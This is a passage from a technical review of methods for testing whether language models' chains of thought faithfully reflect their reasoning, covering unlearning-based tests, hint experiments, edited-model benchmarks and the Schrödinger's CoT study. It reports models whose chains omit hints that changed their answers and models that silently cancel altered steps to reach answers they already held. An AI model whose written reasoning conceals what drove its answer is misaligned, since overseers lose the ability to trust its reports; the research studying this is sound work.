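| Sentence unlearned | Probability of "No" | Direct answer | Soft score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | No | |
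| A rapper, not necessarily good at maths | 0.35 | Yes | 0.55 |
| What his lyrics are about | 0.82 | No | 0.08 |
| Rhymes about numbers | 0.94 | No | −0.04 |

A single flip makes the hard score 1, so the whole chain counts as faithful. Tutek and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that one faithful sentence shows that the chain captures the gist of the model's internal reasoning.

The example also shows that the training targets a claim only loosely. The sentence denies that rapping makes Eminem good at maths, but the forget set contains "good" and "math" and leaves out the negation. FUR makes some words less likely in a certain place, but this doesn't establish whether the model has lost the belief that the sentence expresses.

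### What the test found

Tutek and colleagues ran FUR on four models and four datasets of about 230 questions each. ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA contain science questions. The table gives the percentage of chains with at least one flip, and then the percentage whose answer changed in the older test that adds a mistake to the written chain.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
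|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 39.6 / 16.2 | 44.3 / 18.0 | 29.3 / 29.9 | 30.7 / 32.3 |
| Llama 3B | 64.4 / 31.1 | 68.6 / 45.9 | 64.9 / 65.5 | 71.0 / 48.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.0 / 31.6 | 60.0 / 35.7 | 45.3 / 36.8 | 48.2 / 30.2 |
| Phi-3 | 39.1 / 27.6 | 46.2 / 38.5 | 54.0 / 52.2 | 22.2 / 49.7 |

FUR flipped more answers than the test on the text in 12 of the 16 cases, and the researchers suggest that tests on the text may underestimate faithfulness. I don't think the comparison can support that. The two tests change different things with different strength, and the experimenter can raise FUR's score by raising the learning rate. The lowest FUR score in the table, Phi-3's 22% on StrategyQA, coincides with some of the weakest unlearning. In a trial on 30 questions, the learning rate that the selection rule picks for that case cut the probability of the sentences by only 14%.

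Unlearning a single sentence of the reasoning changed the answer 8% to 32% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

The researchers also looked at what the models wrote after unlearning. In one OpenBookQA example, a single pass moved all the probability from Llama 3 8B's original answer to two other options, and the model's new chain argued against the original answer. To measure this more widely, they had a GPT-4o model compare the old and new chains in cases where the direct answer and the answer after reasoning had both changed to the same new option. The chains supported different answers in 67% to 94% of these cases.

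They take this as a sign that the unlearning went deep. But they had already selected cases in which the model gave a new answer after its chain, and a chain usually supports the answer that follows it. More surprisingly, in up to a third of the cases, the new chain still supported the old answer or the judge couldn't tell which answer it supported.

Human readers mostly didn't pick out the same sentences as FUR. Fifteen volunteers, all graduate students familiar with language processing, rated from 1 to 5 how well 100 sentences supported the model's answer. Their ratings correlated at 0.15 with the soft score. Excluding the sentences whose removal made the original answer more likely raised the correlation to 0.27.

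Tutek and colleagues conclude that faithful steps needn't look convincing to people. That may be right, and earlier evidence supports it. But the same result would appear if the soft score were a poor measure of which sentences matter. Some of the weakness could also come from noise in the ratings, since only one person rated each sentence.

### How many flips could be side effects

Tutek and colleagues call the hard score a lower bound because unlearning can fail to remove what the model relies on, or leave it another way to reach the same answer. But if unlearning can also flip an answer for reasons unrelated to the removed step, the score can be too high as well as too low, and is not a lower bound.

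For example, suppose the model's direct answer comes from an association between the Space Needle and America, and Seattle plays no part in it. Unlearning the sentence about Seattle changes how the MLPs process the words "Space Needle", which may also weaken the association with America. If that flips the answer, FUR counts the chain as faithful, although the model never used the fact about Seattle.

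Tutek and colleagues found that the effects of unlearning a sentence weren't always confined to the question it came from. The sports questions share a lot of knowledge, and unlearning a sentence for one sometimes changed the answers to others. The researchers reasonably say that their specificity check is too strict for these questions, since the others may need the erased fact.

Their strongest statistical evidence is a correlation of 0.935 between efficacy and the share of chains with a flip, across models, datasets and learning rates. The more thoroughly they unlearned a sentence, the more often the answer changed, and they infer that the chains are generally faithful. But a higher learning rate also does more general damage. Their trial of Llama 8B on 30 StrategyQA questions shows all three quantities moving together:

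| Learning rate | Efficacy | Specificity | Chains with a flip | Flips expected from side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 4.6% | 99.2% | 6.7% | 7% |
| 0.000005 | 16.0% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 14% |
| 0.00001 | 39.4% | 94.8% | 33.3% | 36% |
| 0.00003 | 69.5% | 78.9% | 86.7% | 87% |
| 0.00005 | 77.0% | 67.4% | 90.0% | 97% |
| 0.0001 | 80.6% | 59.5% | 96.7% | 99% |

The last column is a rough calculation that isn't in the paper. If each round of unlearning changes the answer to an unrelated question with probability $1-S$, and a chain has $T$ sentences, then a chain with no bearing on the answer would still produce at least one flip with probability

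$$1 - S^{T}.$$

Chains for StrategyQA have 8.5 sentences on average. With one attempt per sentence, a specificity of 95% leaves about a one-in-three chance of at least one flip from side effects. For Llama 8B on this dataset, side effects alone could account for nearly all the flips at every learning rate.

This doesn't hold in every case. At the learning rate chosen for Phi-3 on ARC-Challenge, side effects alone would produce flips in about 5% of chains, but 53% had them. For Llama 3B on StrategyQA, the figures are 25% and 70%. In those cases, unlearning a sentence flipped the answer to its own question much more often than it flipped answers to other questions.

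This rough calculation may overestimate chance flips because it treats the rounds as independent, when a few questions with unstable answers probably flip repeatedly. It may also underestimate them because the published specificity is an average over all the passes of unlearning, including early ones that had barely changed the model, so the damage by the end is probably worse than the average suggests.

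Even if removing a step changes the answer to its own question far more often than it changes answers to other questions, the Space Needle problem remains, because the other questions are mostly about other subjects. An update that disturbs everything the model knows about Eminem could change the answer about the Olympiad and leave 19 of 20 unrelated answers alone.

A better check would be to test the unlearned model on the same subject. If it can no longer place the Space Needle in Seattle but still identifies it as a tower and places Seattle in America, a changed answer to the original question is decent evidence that the fact mattered. The experimenter could also unlearn a true but irrelevant fact about the Space Needle, such as its height, and count how often that changes the answer.

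Another weakness of FUR is that the experimenter can't predict the new answer, as they could with a replacement edit. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the experimenter can predict the answer "France", which would be hard to explain as general damage. FUR counts a change to any other option, and a yes-or-no question has only one other option.

A flip shows that the weights changed by the unlearning affect the answer. It shows that the trace was faithful only if the unlearning also removed the stated fact and little else about the subject, and the model used that fact in the same way when it wrote out its reasoning as when it answered directly. FUR's checks cover part of the first condition, and the rule about matching answers is the only support for the second.

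### Chains that leave out a hint

In December 2025, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* used FUR to challenge a common reading of hint experiments. The researchers added a hint to the prompt that pointed to a different answer from the model's original one. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, a line of metadata, or black squares that marked an option. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer and checked whether the chain gave the hint as a reason. In at least 80% of these cases, the chain left out the hint, so it was unfaithful by the usual standard.

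The researchers then applied FUR to those chains, with the hint still in the prompt. Adding up their published counts over three datasets and three kinds of hint gives these totals:

| Model | Chains that omit the hint | Chains FUR could test | Chains with a flip | Flips as a share of tested chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,570 | 3,155 | 809 | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 745 | 400 | 304 | 76% |
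| Llama 3 8B | 2,503 | 122 | 94 | 77% |

The percentages for the two Llama models are high, but the one for Llama 3 8B is based on 5% of its chains. After a hint, this model often wrote an empty chain or repeated an end-of-text marker, and in other cases its two answers differed. Gemma's results also varied a lot, and with the professor's hint on StrategyQA, none of its 83 chains had a flip.

The answers tested here may also flip easily, because the model gave them only after a hint pointed to them. The researchers chose the learning rate for Gemma on prompts without hints and reused Tutek's settings for the other two models, so they didn't consider how easily a hinted answer changes when they set the unlearning strength.

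If the flips are genuine, these chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful, as the researchers argue. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't help someone who reads the chain to find out whether the model followed the professor.

Two further experiments support the idea that the chains are incomplete, at least for the professor's hint. The researchers sampled 128 chains per question to estimate the chance that at least one of 16 chains would acknowledge the hint. With the professor's hint, the estimate was about 90% for Gemma but below 50% for the two Llama models. Sampling more chains barely raised the chance of acknowledgment for the metadata and black-squares hints.

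They also moved chains between prompts. Let $x$ be the question without a hint, $x_h$ the question with it, $c$ and $c_h$ the chains that the model writes for each, and $p_h$ the probability of the hinted answer. The effect of the hint that passes through the chain, and the effect that bypasses it, are

$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right], \qquad \text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\right].$$

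With the professor's hint, the hint's effect through the chain was clearly above zero for all three models on all three datasets, even though the chains didn't acknowledge the hint. With metadata, most of the effect usually bypassed the chain. The result for the professor's hint is better evidence that the text affected the answer than the flips are, because it needs no unlearning and covers the run in which the model wrote its reasoning. It doesn't show whether the text describes the computation accurately.

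### Training for one kind of faithfulness

If contextual and parametric tests measure related things, training a model to do better on one should improve the other. Sun and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, on OpenBookQA and the logic questions of LogiQA. For each question, a model wrote 40 chains, and the researchers scored them with one test. They either fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring chain or trained it to prefer that chain to the lowest-scoring one, then scored the trained model on every test.

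To measure parametric faithfulness, they replaced FUR's hard score with a finer one, the share of sentences in a chain whose unlearning flips the answer. This way, a chain doesn't score higher merely because it has more sentences and so more chances of a flip. Computing the score takes about 20 minutes per question on an A100 chip, compared with 0.04 seconds for replacing the chain with dots.

Training on a contextual test raised the parametric score in 40 of 48 cases. Training on the parametric score raised contextual scores in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of faithfulness tend to improve together, and that the parametric score is the more reliable target because training on it improves other scores more consistently.

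The second conclusion depends on omitting Llama 3.1 8B after plain fine-tuning from the LogiQA count, where four of its five contextual scores got worse. If that model is included, parametric training helped in 48 of 60 cases, or 80%, compared with 83% in the other direction. If it is left out of both counts, the figures are 85% and 82%. Either way, the two directions look about equally consistent.

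The gains were also small. On OpenBookQA, an average of 19% of sentences flipped the answer, and training directly on the parametric score raised that share by about 5 percentage points. Training on the dots test achieved roughly 83% of that gain with a tiny fraction of the compute.

The scores may have risen together because the models learned to write chains closer to the reasoning behind their answers. Or the models' answers may have become easier to change, since most of these tests give a higher score when interference changes an answer. The paraphrase test instead gives a higher score when the answer stays the same after the chain is reworded. On OpenBookQA, parametric training made that score worse for four of the six trained models. Accuracy on the same questions rose in every case, so the training didn't simply make the models worse, but a more accurate model can still give answers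 that are easier to change.

Sun and colleagues don't claim that their results validate any of the tests. They left out mathematics and code because unlearning a number or an operator in one calculation would probably disrupt its use in others without removing the step.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the study as a chapter, warns that in newer experiments, unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text can also change FUR scores substantially. If so, training on the parametric score may partly select chains whose sentences do the most damage when unlearned.

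## Using edited models to check faithfulness tests

Different tests can disagree about whether the same chain of thought is faithful, and it is hard to say which is right. Sun and colleagues point out that these tests have no gold standard as long as nobody knows what reasoning the model actually used. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) try to create cases where the experimenter does know. They edit a model so that it should have a particular reason for its answer, then check whether a test gives a higher score to an explanation that states this reason than to one that states a different reason.

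### Two copies with the same answer

Suppose an experimenter edits one copy of a model so that it stores Berlin as the capital of France, and a second copy so that it stores London. When asked "Is Paris the capital of France?", both copies should answer "No", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second, and the reverse is true of the explanation that cites London.

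The experimenter gives both explanations to the first copy, one at a time, and runs the faithfulness test on each. *Causal diagnosticity* is how often the faithful explanation gets the higher score:

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{i \in Z} d_i, \qquad d_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F(\bar\varepsilon_i) > F(\tilde\varepsilon_i) \\ 0.5 & \text{if } F(\bar\varepsilon_i) = F(\tilde\varepsilon_i) \\ 0 & \text{if } F(\bar\varepsilon_i) < F(\tilde\varepsilon_i) \end{cases}$$

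Here $Z$ is the set of explanation pairs, $\bar\varepsilon_i$ is the faithful explanation in pair $i$, $\tilde\varepsilon_i$ is the unfaithful one, and $F$ is the test's score for an explanation on the first copy. A perfect test gets 1. A test that scores at random, or always gives both explanations the same score, gets 0.5. A result well below 0.5 means the test usually scores the unfaithful explanation higher.

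Chun Sik Chan and colleagues proposed the basic measure in 2022 for methods that rate the importance of each input word. They could use random ratings as unfaithful explanations. Random text doesn't work as an explanation, so Zaman and Srivastava used knowledge edits instead.

### Four tasks

The benchmark has four tasks:

- **Fact-checking.** The question is, for example, "Is Rihanna a singer?" One copy holds that she is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer, so both should answer "No".
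- **Analogy.** The model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" with a country. One copy has Paris as the capital of France and the other has Lyon, but both have Paris as a French city, so the second copy can still reach "France" by matching cities to countries.
- **Object counting.** The model counts the fruits among an apple, a dog and a grape. In one copy the apple is an animal and the dog is a fruit, so the answer is 2 in both.
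- **Multi-hop reasoning.** The model answers a StrategyQA question, such as whether Baldwin has more children than Eastwood. Eastwood has 7 in both copies, while Baldwin has 3 in one and 4 in the other.

The analogy and counting tasks have 1,000 questions each, and the multi-hop reasoning task has 200. In most runs, Zaman and Srivastava put the edit in the prompt as a "New Fact" instead of changing the model's weights. They also supplied the explanations themselves, mostly as short sentences such as "Rihanna is a lawyer, not singer", because an edited model's own explanation might not mention the edited fact.

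### The scores

Zaman and Srivastava evaluated the four tests by Lanham and colleagues that alter the trace. They replaced the tests' original yes-or-no result with the drop in the probability of the model's answer. In one example, the prompt gives the baseball player Satchel Paige's sport as hurling and asks whether he plays baseball. The probability of "No" is 0.96 after the full explanation and 0.05 after only its first third, "Satchel Paige profess", so the score is 0.91. Paraphrasing a faithful explanation should not change the answer, so for that test they subtract the drop from 1.

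They also graded two other tests. *Simulatability* measures whether an explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer. *CC-SHAP* estimates how much each word of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. It works on explanations written before or after the answer. The table gives the diagnosticity of each test on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

| Test | Qwen: fact-checking | Qwen: analogy | Qwen: counting | Qwen: multi-hop | Gemma: fact-checking | Gemma: analogy | Gemma: counting | Gemma: multi-hop |
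|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens (dots) | 0.828 | 0.561 | 0.630 | 0.682 | 0.893 | 0.810 | 0.843 | 0.585 |
| Early answering | 0.756 | 0.534 | 0.566 | 0.468 | 0.838 | 0.859 | 0.724 | 0.435 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.614 | 0.542 | 0.427 | 0.639 | 0.579 | 0.402 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 | 0.535 | 0.425 | 0.448 | 0.525 | 0.430 | 0.385 | 0.525 |
| CC-SHAP, before the answer | 0.559 | 0.318 | 0.539 | 0.442 | 0.598 | 0.939 | 0.506 | 0.488 |
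| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.554 | 0.345 | 0.551 | 0.438 | 0.540 | 0.898 | 0.466 | 0.658 |
| Simulatability | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.507 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.512 |

Replacing the explanation with dots did best overall, and it was the only test that beat chance on every task with both models. Zaman and Srivastava say that all the other tests failed to beat chance on multi-hop reasoning. Most were close to useless there, but in their table CC-SHAP scored 0.658 on Gemma, which is well above chance for 200 questions.

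A test can also do well on one model and badly on another. On the analogy task, CC-SHAP before the answer scored 0.939 on Gemma and 0.318 on Qwen. On the fact-checking questions, the adding-mistakes test was slightly better than chance on Qwen and worse than chance on Gemma.

### Why the dots did best

The success of the dots test owes a lot to the way the benchmark pairs explanations. Let $z(\varepsilon)$ be the probability of "No" after explanation $\varepsilon$, and $z_{\text{dots}}$ the probability after the dots. If the dots are the same for both explanations, the difference between their scores is

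$$F(\bar\varepsilon) - F(\tilde\varepsilon) = \big(z(\bar\varepsilon) - z_{\text{dots}}\big) - \big(z(\tilde\varepsilon) - z_{\text{dots}}\big) = z(\bar\varepsilon) - z(\tilde\varepsilon).$$

The dots cancel, so the comparison depends only on which explanation leaves the model more confident in its answer. The experimenter could have measured that without any dots. When the prompt describes Rihanna as a researcher, it would be natural for the model to be more confident after a sentence that matches the prompt than after one that describes her as a lawyer.

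Zaman and Srivastava don't discuss this, but their results fit it closely. In the main runs they replaced every character with three dots, so longer explanations became longer rows of dots. When they replaced the whole explanation with just three dots, which makes the cancellation exact, the fact-checking scores rose to 0.948 for Qwen and 0.928 for Gemma. Qwen's score was also 0.948 when they used three stars, dashes, dollar signs or paragraph marks instead. They attribute the improvement to a more natural-looking input, which may also contribute.

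Early answering probably benefits in the same way. On fact-checking, the first third of an explanation often ends before the edited fact appears, as it did with Satchel Paige, so the shortened versions of both explanations in a pair are much the same.

Outside the benchmark, an experimenter usually has one chain of thought and no unfaithful version to compare it with. The score then depends heavily on the model's confidence after the dots, which cancels out when the benchmark compares two chains. A high diagnosticity is therefore weak evidence that the dots test works on a single chain.

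The same arithmetic explains much of the gap between graded and yes-or-no scores. On Qwen, the yes-or-no version of the dots test scored 0.500 on fact-checking, and the graded version scored 0.828. Both explanations lead to "No", and the dots produce the same answer whichever explanation they replace, so the two explanations nearly always tie. Simulatability has a similar problem, because the smaller model can predict "No" equally well from "a researcher, not singer" and "a lawyer, not singer".

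Researchers still use the yes-or-no version. *CASE* (2026), which trains models to write more faithful chains, reports the share of 500 answers that change when dots replace the chain. This use compares rates across many questions and doesn't have to separate two explanations of one answer, so the 0.500 result is no reason to discard it.

### Changing the set-up

Zaman and Srivastava repeated the experiment with other editing methods, explanations and models. The table shows the results for the graded dots test. The first three rows are for Qwen 2.5 7B, and the others are for versions of Qwen 2.5 trained to follow instructions.

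| Set-up | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit in the prompt, supplied explanations | 0.828 | 0.561 | 0.630 | 0.682 |
| Edit in the weights (MEMIT) | 0.498 | 0.768 | 0.496 | Not tested |
| Explanations written by the model | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.528 | 0.507 |
| Instruction-tuned, 7B | 0.578 | 0.934 | 0.663 | 0.640 |
| Instruction-tuned, 32B | 0.692 | 0.358 | 0.942 | 0.500 |
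| Instruction-tuned, 72B | 0.538 | 0.218 | 0.903 | 0.678 |

When the model wrote its own explanations, the dots test scored near chance on all four tasks. Paraphrasing, one of the weakest tests in the main runs, did best, with 0.596 on fact-checking and 0.670 on multi-hop reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava found no significant difference between the two kinds of explanation in the tests' averages, and they consider supplied explanations a strong alternative. But an average over four tasks doesn't show the fall from 0.828 to 0.485 on fact-checking, and the ranking of the tests changed almost completely.

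The tests didn't necessarily fail on the model's own explanations, because on analogy and counting those explanations often didn't reflect the edit. If neither explanation in a pair mentions the edited fact, a test may have nothing to detect. Even so, people want to use these tests on chains that models write themselves, and the benchmark provides little evidence that the dots test works on them.

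Model size had no consistent effect on the scores. Even at 7 billion parameters, the instruction-tuned Qwen scored 0.578 on fact-checking, while the model in the main runs scored 0.828. On the analogy task, the score fell from 0.934 to 0.218 as the models grew, although the edits generally became more reliable.

### Did the edits give the models new reasons?

All these scores depend on the experimenter knowing which explanation is faithful. To check the edits, Zaman and Srivastava measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. If an edit worked, the faithful explanation should have lower perplexity than the unfaithful one. It did in nearly all pairs in fact-checking, somewhat fewer in multi-hop reasoning and counting, and less than half in the analogy task. The researchers suspect that new capitals conflict too strongly with the models' existing knowledge,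 and they call the analogy scores for prompt edits unreliable.

A failed edit can turn the label around. If a copy still has Paris as the capital of France, the explanation about capitals may be its real reason, even though the benchmark labels it unfaithful. Suppose a test picks the truly faithful explanation with probability $q$, and a share $r$ of the labels are the right way around. If the two are independent, the measured diagnosticity is

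$$D = qr + (1-q)(1-r).$$

A test that is right 90% of the time scores 0.90 when every label is right, 0.50 when half of them are, and 0.42 when 40% are. Bad edits can therefore make a good test look no better than chance, or worse. Failed edits cause a different problem in fact-checking. If an edited copy still represents Rihanna as a singer, its answer is based on neither of the two supplied reasons, so neither explanation is faithful.

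Another problem with the analogy task is that every faithful explanation has the form "Paris is a city in France", while every unfaithful one mentions capitals. A test that responds only to wording could therefore score near 0 or near 1, which may be why the results on this task are so extreme, including CC-SHAP's 0.318 and 0.939. In fact-checking, the experimenter could remove the effect of wording by running each pair on both copies, so that each sentence is faithful once and unfaithful once. The analogy task doesn't allow this, because Paris is a French city in both copies.

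Even when the perplexity check succeeds, it can't establish that the edited fact produced the answer. With the edit in the prompt, a sentence that repeats it will be less surprising to the model whether or not the model uses the fact. In the Satchel Paige example, the prompt still gave his sport as hurling when the researchers shortened the explanation, yet the model put a probability of 0.95 on "Yes", the old answer. It seems to have answered "No" earlier because the full explanation contained the words "not baseball". The odd fragment may have confused it, as Zaman and Srivastava say of such inputs in general. But if the model answers "Yes" without the full explanation, hurling is unlikely to be its reason for answering "No".

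A more direct check would be to ask each copy for its answer without an explanation, and keep only the pairs in which both copies answer "No". The experimenter could then restore the original fact and see whether the answer returns to "Yes".

### Prompt edits and weight edits as ground truth

Zaman and Srivastava give several reasons for putting the edits in the prompt. MEMIT can't make the edits for the multi-hop task and needs careful tuning for each model. Earlier work found that models reason over several steps better with facts in the prompt. These are good reasons if the aim is to get a new fact into an answer, but weaker if the aim is to know why the model gave that answer. The old fact is still in the weights, and the explanation can simply match the visible text.

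A weight edit adds no sentence to the prompt for the explanation to match. But on fact-checking, MEMIT cut the success of the edits by about half, so its score of 0.498 there could reflect bad labels. The counting task is more informative because, by the perplexity check, MEMIT's edits held better there than prompt edits did. Even so, the dots test's score fell from 0.630 to 0.496, which would be expected if the test had depended on agreement between the explanation and the prompt. The model may instead have become more likely to write that an apple is an animal without using this when counting.

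Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the choice of editing method makes little difference overall, since they found a significant difference only on fact-checking. That is hard to accept for the dots test, because its 13-point fall on counting is far too large to be chance if they scored all 1,000 questions.

They also acknowledge that the framework depends on edits that hold across different wordings and in further reasoning. They did not test portability, which is whether an edit carries over into further reasoning, because building suitable questions for each edit would have taken too much work. Portability is the most important check for these labels, because they concern the fact a model uses and not just the one it can repeat.

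### How much of the result holds up

The finding that the dots test is the most reliable is weakly supported, because it depends on supplied explanations, edits in the prompt and a comparison in which the dots cancel out. Much of the negative result still holds. On fact-checking with prompt edits, where the edits passed the perplexity check almost every time, adding mistakes, paraphrasing and CC-SHAP still scored between 0.427 and 0.598. Bad edits probably don't explain such low scores on the simplest task, so nobody should treat these tests, as implemented here, as measures of parametric faithfulness.

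The implementation matters, though. A small model added each mistake by replacing one word with something nonsensical, and the replacement could easily miss the edited fact. In one case, the small model changed "Tokyo is a city in Japan" to "Tokyo is a city in desert".

The low scores also count for much less against these tests as measures of contextual faithfulness. "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not singer" both end with "not singer," which gives away the answer. If the model's answer depends equally on either sentence, a contextual test should give the two sentences the same score, and the benchmark would then rate the test at chance. In the 2026 version of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava themselves still recommend tests that corrupt the chain, alongside causal mediation, as a supplement to hint experiments.

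### Other sources of ground truth

Some researchers use human judgement instead of edits. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts label more than 1,000 chains from four models as faithful or unfaithful and mark the steps that showed it. They then used the labels to grade eleven detection methods. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) used the same labels to check a score based on removing steps, and found that the score fails on questions the models got wrong.

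Labels can get mixed up here too. The dataset's documentation swapped the codes for chains with right and wrong answers, and *Two Regimes* found the error only by checking the codes against the answers.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compares whole models and checks whether each measure gives the better score to the model that should be more faithful. This avoids labelling individual chains, but it requires an independent reason to expect one model to be more faithful than another.

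Human labels have the advantage of applying to chains that models really wrote, but an expert sees only the text. A reader who did not know about the edits could not tell which of the two sentences about Rihanna was faithful to which copy.

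## How an intervention can change the process it measures

An experimenter edits a model to learn how the unedited model reasons, but the edit can make the results misleading in two ways. It may damage the model, so that its direct answer and its chain of thought differ for reasons unrelated to the new fact. Or the model may keep all its abilities but reach its answers in a way it would not have without the edit.

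### Small edits and wide damage

Ren and colleagues have a theory of how a small change to the weights can do wide damage. They ran 100,000 pieces of text through a model, recorded the hidden states in several layers, and found the directions along which those states vary. In some directions the states vary a lot, and in others hardly at all. A change too small to matter in a strong direction can exceed the whole of the usual signal in a weak one. They measure this with the *relative change*,

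$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}.$$

$c_k$ is how far the edit moves the hidden state along direction $k$, and $n$ is the number of texts. The singular value $\sigma_k$ is large if the hidden states vary widely along that direction, and $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$ is the typical size of the signal in that direction. Suppose an edit moves the hidden state by 0.01 in each of two directions. If the signal is typically about 1 in the first direction and 0.001 in the second, the relative change is 0.01 in the first and 10 in the second. If further edits push the same way, the relative change grows in proportion to the number of edits.

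In the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a single ROME edit produced a relative change above 1 in 4,095 of 4,096 directions, in six of the seven layers with published figures. This is weaker support for the theory than it looks, because in layers 10 to 30 the average relative change is the same to three figures for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, although these methods change the weights differently. Nearly all of that average comes from the single weakest direction. In layer 10, its singular value is about 75 million times smaller than the largest, and rounding error in single-precision arithmetic could produce a value that small. Relative change may therefore be a poor measure of what each edit did. The researchers also acknowledge that a weak direction needn't matter to the model's answers.

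It is much clearer that the model loses ability than why it does. The table shows its average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems and on three broader tests of reasoning and knowledge, after 10 and 100 successive edits.

| Method | Mathematics, 10 edits | Mathematics, 100 edits | Broader tests, 10 edits | Broader tests, 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
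| ROME | 50.7 | 0.0 | 49.0 | 0.0 |
| RECT | 45.1 | 0.0 | 50.4 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 53.9 | 53.1 | 53.1 | 52.9 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

RECT's 45.1 may be too low, because one of the five scores behind it is identical to the score in another column and could be a misprint. AlphaEdit left the model's reasoning almost intact even after 100 edits, yet its relative changes after one edit were as large as ROME's. So a large relative change isn't enough to predict that a model will stop reasoning well.

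Many faithfulness tests make one edit at a time and then restore the weights, so a collapse after 100 edits doesn't directly affect them, but milder damage might. Suppose an edit adds a 1% chance of a mistake to each sentence the model writes. This would barely affect a direct answer, but a trace of 50 sentences would contain at least one added mistake 39% of the time. Unless the model corrected those mistakes, its direct answer and its answer after the trace would differ more often, regardless of which fact was edited.

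### A model that works around an altered step

A model can also change its method when someone intervenes, yet still perform well. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, looked for this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as it added pairs of three-digit numbers. The task is easy enough that the model might not need its chain of thought.

For 111 + 435, the chain of thought splits 435 into 400, 30 and 5. It then adds these to 111 one at a time, giving 511, 541 and 546. Finally, it states the sum and repeats it in a reminder of what to output. The model's own chains varied a little in format, so the researchers wrote 256 chains with identical wording and different numbers.

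The first experiment changed one number and checked what the model wrote next. If "511 + 30 =" becomes "611 + 30 =", a model that uses the written number should continue with 641. Averaged over five steps of the chain, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time. When it only had to copy the finished sum, it still gave the original sum about half the time, so it must have had another source for that number.

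In a further test, the researchers changed one or both copies of the number 511, which appears twice in a row, first as the result of one addition and then as the start of the next. The model followed a change to the first copy alone 9.4% of the time and a change to the second alone 21.1% of the time, but it followed a change to both every time. Similarly, the model did not follow a change to only the last statement of the sum, but when the researchers changed both statements, it gave the altered sum as its final answer 99.2% of the time. The model evidently does use these numbers, but it relies on something else when the two copies disagree.

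In the second experiment, the model continued freely after an altered step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all 3,072 continuations, and two people labelled 60 of them, which came from only five additions.

| Continuation | What the model does | Human labels (of 60) | Claude's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Points out the error and fixes it | 44 | 66.6% |
| Follow-through | Carries the error to a wrong answer | 2 | 11.7% |
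| Recovery | Adds a step that cancels the error without mentioning it | 6 | 15.7% |
| Override | Reasons with the error, then gives the right answer anyway | 8 | 6.0% |

Kang and colleagues class the first two as reasoning and the last two as justification of an answer the model already had. Override fits that description well, but recovery is less clear. In their example, they changed the 100 in 252 + 100 + 70 + 5 to 500, and the model subtracted 325. This restores the 175 in the question, which the model could do without knowing the final sum. A correction is also ambiguous, because the model might detect either the bad addition itself or a conflict with an answer it has already computed.

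These categories also show a problem with the older test, which adds a mistake to the chain and counts an unchanged answer as unfaithful. A model that openly corrects the mistake and then reasons properly gets the same score as one that ignores its chain.

### Evidence that attention shifts

In the other two experiments, the researchers looked inside the network, mainly at the second addition, where the model followed the altered number 21.1% of the time. In one, they left the text unchanged and replaced the number's hidden state at a single layer with one from a run that had a different number and a fully consistent chain. The model mostly followed the new number when they did this in layers 5 to 19, and mostly kept to the original in earlier or later layers.

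A late replacement probably fails because the rest of the network has already read the number. The researchers suggest that early replacements fail because the early layers check the number against the rest of the chain and mark it as suspect. A replacement in the middle layers would come after this check, so the new number would not be marked.

The last experiment tests whether the model then directs its attention elsewhere. The researchers recorded attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on every earlier one, from 20 other additions with unaltered chains. When they forced these patterns on the model as it read the altered chains, it followed the altered number 73.3% of the time. With patterns from 20 additions whose chains had an altered number, the rate was 14.7%. Borrowing a pattern from another problem therefore can't explain the rise, and the model seems to rely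 on the written number much more when the alteration hasn't changed its attention.

This is good evidence that the alteration changed how the model worked, but it comes from one step of one task. Normal attention patterns also raised the rate at most other steps, but not when the model copied the finished sum. The researchers think the borrowed patterns also do some damage at that step. In a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and in GPT-OSS-20B with other prompts, most steps followed the altered number either almost always or almost never.

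It is still unknown how the network marks a suspect number. Subtracting a direction associated with backtracking from the hidden state raised the rate from 21.1% to 56.6%, while subtracting random directions of similar size had no meaningful effect. But the backtracking direction barely resembled the average difference between altered and unaltered runs, and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

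### Does the lesson apply to edited weights?

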